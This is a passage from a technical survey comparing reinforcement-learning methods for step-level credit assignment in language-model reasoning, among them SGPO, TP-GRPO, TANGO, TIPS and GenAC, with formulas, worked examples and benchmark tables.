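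The method, SGPO, applies this reward equally to the whole solution, unlike CAPO. If four solutions go wrong at steps 1, 3, 3 and 5, their advantages are −1.05, −0.30, −0.30 and +1.65. Training therefore makes the fourth solution's wrong final step more likely, along with the four correct steps before it.

The same effect appears in the paper's proof, which covers an idealised problem with two steps and a perfect judge. Let p be the chance that the first step is correct, and q the chance that the second step is correct when the first one is. The average update pushes towards each correct choice in proportion to the following.

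| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | p(1 − p)q | pq(1 − q) |
| SGPO | p(1 − p) | p²q(1 − q) |

With partial credit, the model learns the first step faster because the update to that step no longer depends on getting the second step right. It learns the second step more slowly because solutions that fail there now earn some reward. Chen and colleagues prove that, starting from p = q = 0.5, SGPO has the higher chance of solving the whole problem after every update. Its lead after the first update is small, at 29.0 percent against 28.2 percent.

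In the main experiments, SGPO used this reward only for groups with no right answer, and only during the first three of twelve passes through the training problems. These are the average scores on nine mathematics benchmarks.

| Solver | Before training | GRPO | SGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.9 | 63.7 | 64.9 to 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.9 | 40.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.7 | 44.4 | 45.1 |
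| QwQ-32B | 78.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

The range in the first row covers four judges with the standard reward formula. An early abstract of *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* called the gains consistent, but in the published version Chen and colleagues (2026) state that they are not uniform across benchmarks. For example, the 14-billion-parameter solver scored 4.5 points below GRPO on a Chinese graduate entrance examination.

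A separate experiment with a fixed set of solutions gives better evidence that failed solutions contain useful information. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only on groups with no right answer raised its average on four benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for training only on right answers.

Chen and colleagues argue that SGPO is not knowledge distillation, because the solver never imitates the judge's text and the judge need not solve the problem. The results with QwQ-32B support this, since the judge was DeepSeek-V3, which is not a long-reasoning model. But the reference solutions are another source of knowledge, and a judge that follows one closely may score a valid alternative too low. SGPO's formula also rewards padding. Adding five trivial steps to the start of the coat solution raises its reward from 0.27 to 0.88, although the solver has less opportunity to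 learn this if SGPO is used for only part of training.

Giving each step its own credit may work better than combining the scores into one reward. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two approaches on the task of writing tests for faulty programs. Computing a separate advantage for each step gave the best results, with a success rate of 27.7 percent, compared with 25.2 percent for GRPO.

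### TP-GRPO: using the solver's own corrections

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the knowledge a critic needs by having it look for mistakes the solver has already noticed. Its method, TP-GRPO, is for models that write a long reasoning trace followed by a short answer summarising the successful line of thought.

If the final answer is right, the critic searches the trace for remarks such as "wait" or "I made a mistake". It traces each remark back to the step that caused the error and judges the steps in between. If the answer is wrong, the critic marks the parts of the trace that reappear in the final summary as faulty and treats the rest as uncertain. This can mark sound steps as faulty when they are part of the failed line of reasoning.

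A program then merges neighbouring steps with the same label into one "thought", which gets a single reward. Adding an easy step to a sound passage therefore earns no extra process reward. Because the labels alternate, the rewards from later thoughts cancel in pairs when the algorithm sums them to the end of the solution. This leaves the following advantages, where r̂ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, m is the share of right answers in the group, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

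| Final answer | Part of the trace | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| right | sound thought | r̂ |
| right | mistaken thought | r̂ − αm |
| wrong | used in the summary | r̂ |
| wrong | not used in the summary | 0 |

This avoids the problem with *DeepSeekMath*'s summed step rewards, which penalize correct early steps for later errors. TP-GRPO also penalizes mistaken thoughts more as the solver gets better at a problem, which leaves more room for trial and error on hard problems.

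On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter solver averaged 50.1 percent with TP-GRPO and 49.6 with GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter solver, the averages were 67.2 and 65.3. TP-GRPO used far fewer updates (140 against 850 for the smaller solver), but the comparison overstates its advantage. He and colleagues discarded solutions that received no process reward, so the solver generated more than it trained on. They also chose the smaller solver's final version partly by its score on AIME 2025, one of the test sets.

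He and colleagues also tested whether the critic's ability matters. They trained the smaller solver with three different critics and averaged its scores on four of the benchmarks. The solver averaged 51.6 percent with Qwen3-32B, 51.3 with Qwen3-4B and 51.1 with Gemma-3-12B, up from 49.3 before training. The similar results suggest that TP-GRPO doesn't need a much stronger critic. But GRPO without any critic also averaged 51.1, so Qwen3-32B added only 0.5 points that a weaker critic could lose.

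## TANGO: a solver and a step critic trained in turns

CAPO, SGPO and TP-GRPO keep the critic fixed while the solver learns. TANGO, introduced in *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025), trains the two models in turns, both by reinforcement learning. Its critic writes a verdict on every step and then one on the whole solution. The critic's reward depends on format and on whether the final verdict is correct, so TANGO needs known answers but no step labels.

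### The training loop

Each cycle consists of three solver updates and one critic update. In a solver update, the solver writes five solutions to each problem, the critic writes one critique of each solution, and a program converts the step verdicts into rewards. In a critic update, the solver writes one solution per problem and the critic writes five critiques of it, which GRPO compares with each other. A critique earns

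$$r = c + 0.8 f$$

where c is 1 if the final verdict matches whether the answer is right, and 0 if not. The format score f starts at 1 and falls for each broken rule, such as a missing justification or a mismatch in step numbering. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the step verdicts are true.

The critic trains alone for 40 updates before the solver starts, so that it can learn the format and reach reasonable accuracy.

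The solver was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zha and colleagues first fine-tuned on step-by-step solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The plain GRPO baseline started from the same fine-tuned model. The critic was Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is worse at mathematics than the solver but can read longer inputs. Knowledge transfer from a stronger critic could explain CAPO's gains, but it is a much less plausible explanation for TANGO's.

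### Keeping the critic from rejecting everything

Early in training, most of the solver's answers were wrong. A critic that always answered "incorrect" was therefore usually right, and with ordinary GRPO the critic quickly collapsed into doing that. Zha and colleagues countered this by multiplying each critique's advantage by a weight:

$$A_i = s_i \cdot \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}, \qquad s_+ \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_+}}, \quad s_- \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_-}}$$

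Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions, smoothed over recent batches. The weight s₊ applies to critiques of right solutions and s₋ to critiques of wrong ones.

If 64 of 256 solutions are correct, each correct one counts 1.73 times as much as a wrong one, which raises the correct solutions' share of the total weight from 25 to 37 percent. The square root therefore removes only part of the imbalance. StepWiser had the opposite problem, a critic that drifted towards approval, and removed the imbalance completely by discarding examples.

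Reweighting also can't rescue a critic that has already collapsed, because critiques that all earn the same reward still have advantages of zero.

### From step verdicts to advantages

If a solution has K steps, step k earns

$$r_k = \frac{y_k}{K}, \qquad y_k = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the critic accepts the step} \\ -1 & \text{if it rejects the step} \end{cases}$$

TANGO normalises these rewards over the group and sums them to the end of the solution, as *DeepSeekMath* does. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of all the step rewards in the group, and j for the token's step, a weighted average combines this step advantage with the ordinary GRPO advantage:

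$$A^{\text{step}}_j = \sum_{k=j}^{K} \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad A_j = (1 - \alpha) A^{\text{out}} + \alpha A^{\text{step}}_j$$

Under GRPO, the mixing weight α starts at 0.1 and decays exponentially to 0.001. Zha and colleagues wanted the critic to guide early exploration but have little influence later, when the solver might exploit it. *STRIDE* (2026), which builds on the same framework, identifies the mixture as a source of instability, because a critic's step rewards are hard to align with the true outcome.

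Summing to the end has the same drawback as in *DeepSeekMath*. One example is a group containing the coat solution, in which steps 3 and 4 are wrong, and four flawless five-step solutions. If the critic judges every step correctly, the coat solution has these advantages at the start of training:

| Step | From the outcome | From the steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | −1.80 | −0.59 | −2.39 |
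| 2 (sound) | −1.80 | −0.62 | −2.42 |
| 3 (wrong) | −1.80 | −0.65 | −2.45 |
| 4 (wrong) | −1.80 | −0.31 | −2.11 |
| 5 (sound) | −1.80 | +0.03 | −1.77 |

The sound opening steps receive larger penalties than the wrong multiplication in step 4. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which studies models that operate graphical interfaces, also normalises step rewards over the whole group, but it gives each step only its own normalised reward. Under that rule, the step advantages before weighting would be +0.29 for each sound step and −3.39 for each wrong one.

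### Why dividing by K does not remove the effect of length

Zha and colleagues divide by K so that the solver has no incentive to write more or fewer steps. This works before normalisation, because the rewards of a fully accepted solution add up to 1 whatever its length, but normalisation then changes the result.

When every solution in a group has the same number of steps, dividing by K has no effect unless the rewards barely vary. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a study of AI agents, shows that normalising within a group otherwise cancels any constant that multiplies the rewards.

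When the lengths differ, 1/K is no longer a constant. Suppose a group contains two fully correct solutions, one with four steps and one with eight. The first has four rewards of 0.25 and the second has eight of 0.125. The mean of the twelve rewards is 0.167 and their standard deviation is 0.059, so each step of the shorter solution gets +1.41 and each step of the longer one gets −0.71. Summed from the first token, these give

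$$4 \times 1.41 \approx +5.7, \qquad 8 \times (-0.71) \approx -5.7.$$

Training therefore favours the shorter solution and discourages the longer one, although the critic accepted every step of both. An identity in *SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training models for conversation, makes the cause clear. Without discounting, and with S for the sum of a solution's step rewards, the advantage at its first token is

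$$A^{\text{step}}_1 = \frac{S - K\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Dividing by K makes S independent of length, but normalisation subtracts the mean μ once for every step. A longer solution therefore loses more when μ is positive and gains more when μ is negative. If the critic had rejected every step of both solutions, the signs would reverse, and the eight-step failure would get +5.7.

The next table compares this rule with plain rewards of +1 and −1. The second group adds a four-step solution in which every step is wrong.

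| Group | Solution | Rewards of ±1 | Rewards of ±1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct solutions | 4 steps, correct | 0 | +5.7 |
| | 8 steps, correct | 0 | −5.7 |
| With a failure added | 4 steps, correct | +2.3 | +4.0 |
| | 8 steps, correct | +4.6 | +2.7 |
| | 4 steps, all wrong | −6.9 | −6.7 |

In the second group, dividing by K prevents the longer correct solution from earning more, which would encourage padding. In the first group, it creates a preference that plain rewards would not.

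With α at 0.1, the advantages in the first group contribute +0.57 and −0.57 to the update, and the outcome contributes nothing because both answers are right. By the time α reaches 0.001, the effect is negligible. So any pressure on length acts mainly at the start of training, and its direction differs between problems where the critic accepts most steps and those where it rejects most. Zha and colleagues do not report how the number of steps changed during training.

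### Results for the solver

Zha and colleagues tested TANGO with GRPO and two related algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE++, which compute baselines differently. They trained every solver for 200 updates. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and on four tests of other kinds of reasoning.

| Algorithm | Mathematics, outcome reward only | Mathematics, TANGO | Other reasoning, outcome reward only | Other reasoning, TANGO |
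|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 | 46.1 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
| RLOO | 37.2 | 46.7 | 57.4 | 61.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.1 | 46.9 | 57.0 | 61.6 |

Zha and colleagues emphasise that TANGO doubled GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 10 to 20 percent, but this is only three more problems out of 30, with one attempt at each. The gains on larger sets are better evidence. Accuracy rose from 74.6 to 81.4 percent on MATH500 (34 more problems) and from 36.9 to 43.9 percent on OlympiadBench. TANGO also improved all three algorithms by similar amounts. A later revision of *RL Tango* reports improvements with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both solver and critic.

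TANGO's solver matched the accuracy of 200 GRPO updates after only 60, which Zha and colleagues describe as a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. Reaching that point also took 20 critic updates and the 40 warm-up updates, for a total of 120 across both models. The critic must also write a critique of every solution.

The experiments show more clearly that TANGO speeds up learning than that it raises the accuracy a model can eventually reach. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers trained from the same base model, averages 42.9 percent on the five mathematics benchmarks. The model trained with plain GRPO was still 5.9 points below that when its run ended, and a longer run might have closed some of the gap to TANGO.

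It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from written criticism. PRIME, an earlier method, trains a discriminative critic alongside the solver and, like TANGO, uses only final answers. Zha and colleagues reproduced it with the same data and base model, and it averaged 44.8 percent, compared with 49.5 for a TANGO solver trained for 300 updates. Most of that lead comes from solving three more problems on AIME 2025 and four more on AMC 2023. On MATH500 and OlympiadBench, TANGO led by only 2.0 and 1.6 points.

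### An experiment with true step labels

The mathematics training data had no step labels, so Zha and colleagues could not track the accuracy of the critic's step verdicts in that run. They tracked it on a simpler task, in which the solver joins the last letters of the words in a list, handling one word per step. A program can check every step. Both models started from Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained on lists of up to 10 words. The test lists had up to 12 words.

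| Setting | Solver | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained | highest accuracy | step and final verdicts kept improving |
| Solver frozen | – | improved, then levelled off |
| Critic frozen | no progress for 20 updates, final accuracy below plain GRPO | almost unchanged |
| Plain GRPO | between the two trained solvers above | – |

The frozen critic was inaccurate, and its step rewards misled the solver. The solver began to improve only as α fell and the outcome reward came to dominate, and it never matched a solver trained with plain GRPO. An inaccurate step critic can therefore be worse than having no critic, even when its rewards have a low and falling weight.

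This does not show that freezing a critic is harmful in itself. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a frozen critic wrote feedback that the solver used to revise its answers, and the reward was the correctness of the last revision. The solver's accuracy on its first attempt rose by about 30 percent in relative terms. That critic had already been trained, and its verdicts never served as rewards, so its mistakes could do less damage.

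*$V_1$* (2026) also supports keeping the critic's training up to date. It trained one model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. The model did better on every benchmark when it learned to compare its own current programs than when it learned from a fixed set written by the initial model.

### Must a critic with the right final verdict judge the steps well?

Zha and colleagues expect the critic's step verdicts to improve without step labels, because a critique that finds the real errors is more likely to end with the right final verdict. TANGO's format helps because the critic writes the step verdicts first and can base its final verdict on them.

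Shengda Fan and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, TIPS, trains only a critic and again rewards only its final verdict. They prove that

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information about the true step labels Y that the critic's written reasoning Z adds to what is already in R, the model's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about D (whether the solution is correct) given R. The second is the entropy corresponding to the critic's error rate P_e. The third is the uncertainty about D that would remain even if all the step labels were known.

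Suppose the critic has an even chance of guessing the outcome before it writes, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If its final verdict is wrong 10 percent of the time, the second term is 0.47, and if the third term is 0.10, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. But if the critic can already partly predict the outcome from a quick look at the solution, so that the initial uncertainty is only 0.5 bits, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

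The bound is weak even at its best, because the outcome is either correct or incorrect and the right-hand side can therefore never exceed 1 bit. Locating the first error in an eight-step solution, or finding that there is none, has nine possible answers and can take up to 3.2 bits. A critic could satisfy the bound by detecting only that there is an error somewhere. The bound also applies to the reasoning as a whole, while the solver's rewards depend on the verdicts printed for each step.

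The coat problem is a counterexample. A critic could solve the problem itself, get £57, and judge the solution's answer of £76 to be wrong. It could then accept steps 1 to 4, reject step 5 because it does not give £57, and end with "incorrect". If it justified each verdict, it would earn the full reward of 1.8. TANGO would then penalise the valid subtraction in step 5 and reward both steps that contain errors.

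One of the critiques published in *RL Tango* comes close to this. The problem asks for how many integers n the expression

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n^2) - (\log n)^2}{\log n - 3}}$$

is a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The answer is 901, and the solver gives 1000. In step 11, the solver lists ranges for log n, beginning with 0 to 1. The critic misreads them as ranges for n and rejects the step on the grounds that no integer lies between 0 and 1. The first real error is in step 12, where the solver divides a positive number by a negative one and calls the result positive. The critic rejects that step too, but because of the same misreading. Its final verdict is right, so training would reinforce the whole critique.

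A critique can also make accurate observations and still reach the wrong verdict. In one example from the last-letter task, the critic identifies all three of the solver's wrong letters but still judges the solution correct. That critique receives no reward for its verdict, and training would usually make its accurate observations less likely.

### Evidence from TANGO, TIPS and StepWiser

In the last-letter experiment, step verdicts improved without step labels. But the task is unusually favourable because an answer is right only if every letter is right, so the correctness of the steps completely determines the outcome.

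TANGO's critic scored 43.9 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, scored 32.6 when prompted to act as a critic. Zha and colleagues call their result the best among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they left out of their comparison the critic trained on PRM800K, which scored 56.5, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which scored 73.5.

TIPS provides stronger support. Fan and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on just 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong. One model's ProcessBench score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 and the other's from 60.3 to 85.2. Two controls help to explain the gains:

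- When the first model gave verdicts without written reasoning, training added 0.7 points instead of 13.9.
- When the same model trained on solving problems instead of judging solutions, its ProcessBench score fell slightly, to 62.8, so better problem solving does not account for the gain.

The explanations improved less reliably than the scores did. Two annotators examined the first model's critiques of 60 solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47, but its explanation was accurate in only 38 of those. The higher ProcessBench scores also brought little benefit in choosing the best of eight answers, where the second model's accuracy rose from 72.8 to 73.3 percent.

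TIPS also failed with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The accuracy of the model's final verdicts rose quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest that a weaker model learns a shortcut for predicting whether a solution is wrong without locating the error. A version of the model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures. Fan and colleagues recommend stopping training when the accuracy of final verdicts levels off and critiques begin to get shorter.

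This failure is relevant to TANGO, whose critic started from the base version of the same model. In the mathematics run, Zha and colleagues could track only final verdicts, which improved steadily. The step verdicts could have worsened unnoticed, and a single ProcessBench score at the end cannot rule that out. TANGO's changing supply of solutions might make such shortcuts harder to learn, but the experiments don't test this.

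Outcome labels also carry less information about steps in tasks outside mathematics. When Fan and colleagues trained critics for AI agents, average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, and one critic got worse on one of the four benchmarks. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even if every step it did take was correct.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gap between StepWiser's score of 61.9 and TANGO's 43.9 to step labels, but it may also reflect the amount of training. StepWiser's critic had 800 updates of 1,024 judgments each, or about 820,000 chunks. TANGO's critic had about 140 updates of 256 solutions each in the 300-update run, or about 36,000 solutions. The two also started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and StepWiser's critic judged one chunk at a time.

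The TIPS scores show that a critic trained without step labels can outperform StepWiser, but those scores come from newer models that scored above 60 before training. No published experiment compares step labels with outcome labels while holding the model, the data and the amount of training fixed. The closest is a test by Fan and colleagues, where a critic trained on labels from sampled continuations scored 61.7 and the TIPS critic with the same starting model scored 77.7. Only the TIPS critic wrote out its reasoning, so the labels alone may not explain the difference.

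## GenAC: a critic that reasons about the chance of success

The critic in GenAC (Generative Actor-Critic) predicts how likely the solver is to reach the right answer from a given point, whereas TANGO's critic judges whether each step is correct. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a problem about where two curves have parallel tangents. After a correct start, the critic puts the chance of success at 0.6. The solver then dismisses a valid solution in step 4, and the critic's next prediction is 0.1.

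The step lowered the solver's chance of success by 0.5. This change in value, which Setlur and colleagues call progress, is the step's advantage. A step checker would also penalize step 4. In the earlier 7^100 problem, however, an accurate value critic would penalize the valid long multiplication and reward the false step about 3^100, while a step checker would do the opposite.

PPO trains a second network, a value critic, which is normally discriminative. GRPO became popular partly because it doesn't need a critic. Shan and colleagues argue that value critics failed because a single pass through the network is too little computation, and that written reasoning can supply the additional computation needed.

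### The argument that one-pass critics are too weak

The argument relies on two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains those that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, even if the steps must come one after another. TC0 contains those that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The layers can grow wider, within limits. Such a circuit can do a lot of work in parallel but has little room for long chains of dependent steps.

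Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer of fixed depth and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. Feng and Zhong (2023) constructed tasks whose values are P-complete to compute in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be converted into it with little computation. If TC0 contained one such problem, it would contain all of P. Most researchers doubt that it does, but the question was open as of August 2026.

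In one of these tasks, the solver works out the gates of a logic circuit one at a time and earns a reward if the last gate outputs 1. To act well, the solver only has to pick a gate whose inputs it already knows, but predicting the reward from the start is hard because it requires evaluating the whole circuit.

The theorem concerns the best achievable reward in tasks built to be difficult. GenAC's critic predicts how often a particular solver succeeds on math problems, and the theorem does not cover that prediction. The theorem's limits also apply to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, while a training algorithm can use rough predictions on inputs of ordinary length.

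Taken literally, the argument would rule out GenAC's critic as well. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers can solve every problem in P if their written reasoning can grow as a power of the input's length. GenAC's critic can write at most 1,024 tokens and averages about 300. Even reasoning that grows with the logarithm of the input's length leaves a transformer in TC0, so reasoning with a fixed limit does too. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that a longer reasoning budget gives strictly more power, but only for budgets at least as long as the input, and the critic's reasoning is usually shorter than its input. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the theory and their system.

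### A test from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Shan and colleagues also tested the claim directly. They froze one solver, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. The test set had 14,190 partial solutions to 1,024 problems, and they estimated the true value of each partial solution from 16 continuations. They trained each critic ten times with different random seeds.

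The discriminative critics had about the same error at every size, and their results varied widely between seeds. The generative critics had lower error at every size, improved with size, and varied less between seeds. Poor tuning of the discriminative critics is unlikely to explain the gap, because Shan and colleagues searched over learning rates and training lengths for them but used a single setting for the generative critics.

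But besides writing, the generative critics had the advantages of learning from GPT-5's reasoning and having a description of the solver in their prompt. On problems like those in training, the mean squared error was 0.067 for the pretrained discriminative critic and 0.053 for the generative one. In a separate test, removing the description of the solver raised the generative critic's error by 0.007, about half the gap between the two critics.

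### Telling the critic about the solver

The critic's prompt includes the solver's parameter count and a running average of its success rate, for example 0.29. It also contains instructions to assess the problem's difficulty, infer the solver's ability from its partial solution, and look for progress, errors or confusion. The critic ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which a program divides by 10. Shan and colleagues call this In-Context Conditioning.

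A value critic needs this information because the chance of success depends on the solver. A model with 8 billion parameters may fail to solve a problem that is trivial for GPT-5, and GPT-5 can't infer from the problem alone which model is attempting it. The table gives the mean squared error of several critics.

| Critic | With solver description | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 | 0.164 |
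| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same critic after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

Taking square roots gives GPT-5 a typical error of about 40 percentage points without the description and 36 with it. The description helps, but knowing two facts about a solver helps much less than practice at predicting its results. The fully trained critic's typical error was still 23 points, and only a small part of that can come from noise in the 16 continuations. A fall from 0.6 to 0.1 should stand out against such errors, but many smaller changes will not.

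Training has three stages. First, GPT-5 writes predictions with reasoning for one partial solution to each of 12,800 problems, and the critic learns to imitate them. Second, the critic trains by reinforcement learning while the solver stays frozen. For a prediction v̂ and an outcome r of 1 or 0, the critic earns

$$1 - (r - \hat{v})^2,$$

or 0 if its output has no readable score. If the true chance is p, the average reward for a readable prediction is

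$$1 - p(1 - p) - (p - \hat{v})^2,$$

which is highest when v̂ = p. The critic therefore does best by predicting the true chance, and each finished rollout supplies the outcome, so training needs no Monte Carlo labels. The signal is noisy, however. When p is 0.6, a perfect prediction earns 0.84 or 0.64 depending on luck, while a prediction that is off by 0.1 loses only 0.01 on average.

In the third stage, the solver and critic train together on the same rollouts. A program divides each solution into segments of about 120 tokens, and the critic writes a separate analysis of each segment. Skipping the imitation stage raised the error before joint training slightly, from 0.051 to 0.056, but the length of the critic's reasoning then fluctuated much more.

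Shan and colleagues also tested whether the pretrained critics could pick the best of several possible next segments. With two candidates, the generative critic was right 71 percent of the time and the discriminative one 60 percent. With eight, the figures were 33 and 20 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for a random choice.

The generative critic's advantage was larger on unfamiliar problems. Its error was 20 percent lower than the discriminative critic's on problems like those in training, 39 percent lower on MATH500, and about 50 percent lower on AIME 2024 and on the science questions in GPQA. Shan and colleagues think this helps explain why GenAC keeps improving as the solver changes, but the test used the same solver throughout.

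### Results for the solver

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 updates, with eight rollouts for each of 128 problems per update. GenAC had one run. GRPO and VC-PPO (a version of PPO with a pretrained discriminative value critic) each had three runs, which are averaged below.

| Benchmark | GRPO | VC-PPO | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.1 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 74.5 |
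| MATH500 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Minerva Math | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.3 |
| Average | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.9 |

GenAC's lead over VC-PPO comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the other four benchmarks, the two differ by half a point or less. VC-PPO's runs averaged between 50.4 and 51.2 percent, and GenAC's single run averaged 0.7 points higher than the best of them. More runs could widen or remove that lead. GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per update as PPO.

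### When a baseline leaves the objective unchanged

Shan and colleagues argue that a value critic resists reward hacking because its predictions serve only as a baseline, which does not change what the solver is trained to achieve. They report no experiment testing this, but the conditions under which it holds follow from the mathematics.

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the solver writes a after the partial solution s, R the outcome reward, and b(s) the baseline. The average update follows

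$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(R - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

At any point in the solution, the baseline's contribution averages to

$$b(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The result holds however wrong the baseline is, as long as it does not depend on the choice of a, the update treats it as a constant, and the rollouts come from the current solver.

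Many algorithms also use the critic's later predictions in place of the outcome, which is called bootstrapping. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed a formula from earlier work that controls how much they do so. Without discounting, it is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \left[ r_{t+k} + \hat{V}(s_{t+k+1}) - \hat{V}(s_{t+k}) \right].$$

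Here V̂ is the critic's prediction, r is zero until the end of the solution, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V̂(s_t), the outcome minus a baseline. With λ = 0, the estimate is the change in the critic's prediction over one step. If e(s) is the critic's error at s, the errors add the following to the advantage:

$$-e(s_t) + (1 - \lambda) \sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1} e(s_{t+k}).$$

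The first term is an error in the baseline and averages out. The other terms generally don't average out, because they depend on what the solver writes next. They disappear only when λ = 1.

Suppose the solver is equally likely to take either of two steps. The first leads to success 90 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, but the second looks more convincing, so the critic predicts a 0.3 chance of success after the first and 0.6 after the second. With λ = 1, the first step's advantage is 0.7 higher on average, whatever the critic predicts. With λ = 0, the second step's advantage is 0.3 higher, so training makes the worse step more likely. The critic's prediction then acts as a reward, and the solver can raise it by writing text that the critic overrates.

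GenAC uses λ = 1, so the claim about its objective is largely correct. Solvers gain nothing directly from padding, which they used to exploit CAPO's step penalties, because no step has its own reward. But λ = 1 also means that credit within a single rollout does not come from the change in the critic's prediction. The next table returns to the tangent problem, assuming the final answer is wrong and the value before step 3 was 0.5.

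| Part of the solution | Value before and after | Change in value | Advantage with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 (sound) | 0.5 → 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Step 4 (error) | 0.6 → 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Remaining steps | 0.1 → 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The sound step gets almost as large a penalty as the error. It gets the right credit only on average across rollouts. Of ten rollouts that continue from step 3, six succeed and give the step +0.5, and four fail and give it −0.5, for an average of +0.1.

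A more accurate critic therefore reduces noise in GenAC but does not locate the mistake in a particular solution. This may explain the modest gains. When the solver has an even chance of success, the randomness of the outcome alone contributes 0.25 to the average squared advantage. Replacing a critic that has an error of 0.067 with one that has an error of 0.053 lowers the total by only about 4 percent.

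GenAC's implementation also departs from the ideal conditions. PPO's clipping and the normalisation of advantages across a batch make the result approximate. The running success rate in the critic's prompt includes the reward of the rollout being judged, though only as one of many. The published pseudocode doesn't make clear whether a segment's value is based only on the text before it or also on the segment itself. If it includes the segment, the baseline would depend on the solver's choice, and step 4 would get −0.1 while the sound step before it would get −0.6.

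Even a valid baseline can affect which solution training reaches. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared baselines that made updates equally noisy and found that learning still proceeded differently. With natural policy gradient, the baseline with the least noise could lead to an inferior solution. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) examines a likely reason: some baselines make an algorithm raise the probability of whatever it happened to sample by too much. If the true chance of success is 0.6 but the critic predicts 0.1, each success gets an advantage of +0.9 instead of +0.4. A critic that is consistently too pessimistic could make the solver settle early on the first method that works.

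The protection also covers only flaws in the critic. If the program that checks answers has a flaw, the unchanged objective rewards solutions that exploit it, and an accurate value critic will predict a high chance of success for them.

### In-Context Value Learning: more information instead of more writing

In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue instead that value critics are weak because they usually have too little information about the right answer and how the solver behaves. Their critic reads other rollouts for the same problem, each with its reward, and predicts a value at every token in one pass, without writing any reasoning.

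The researchers trained the critic on 32 rollouts per problem from Qwen3-1.7B and tested it at nine points in each of 16 solutions. The extra rollouts reduced the squared error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a solution, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last third. Prediction loss also fell by about 10 percent with each doubling of the number of training rollouts.

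These gains weaken the claim that one-pass critics are limited mainly by a lack of sequential computation. GenAC's description of the solver provides the same kind of information in much less detail. No published experiment compares the two critics on the same solver or includes the other rollouts in a generative critic's input.

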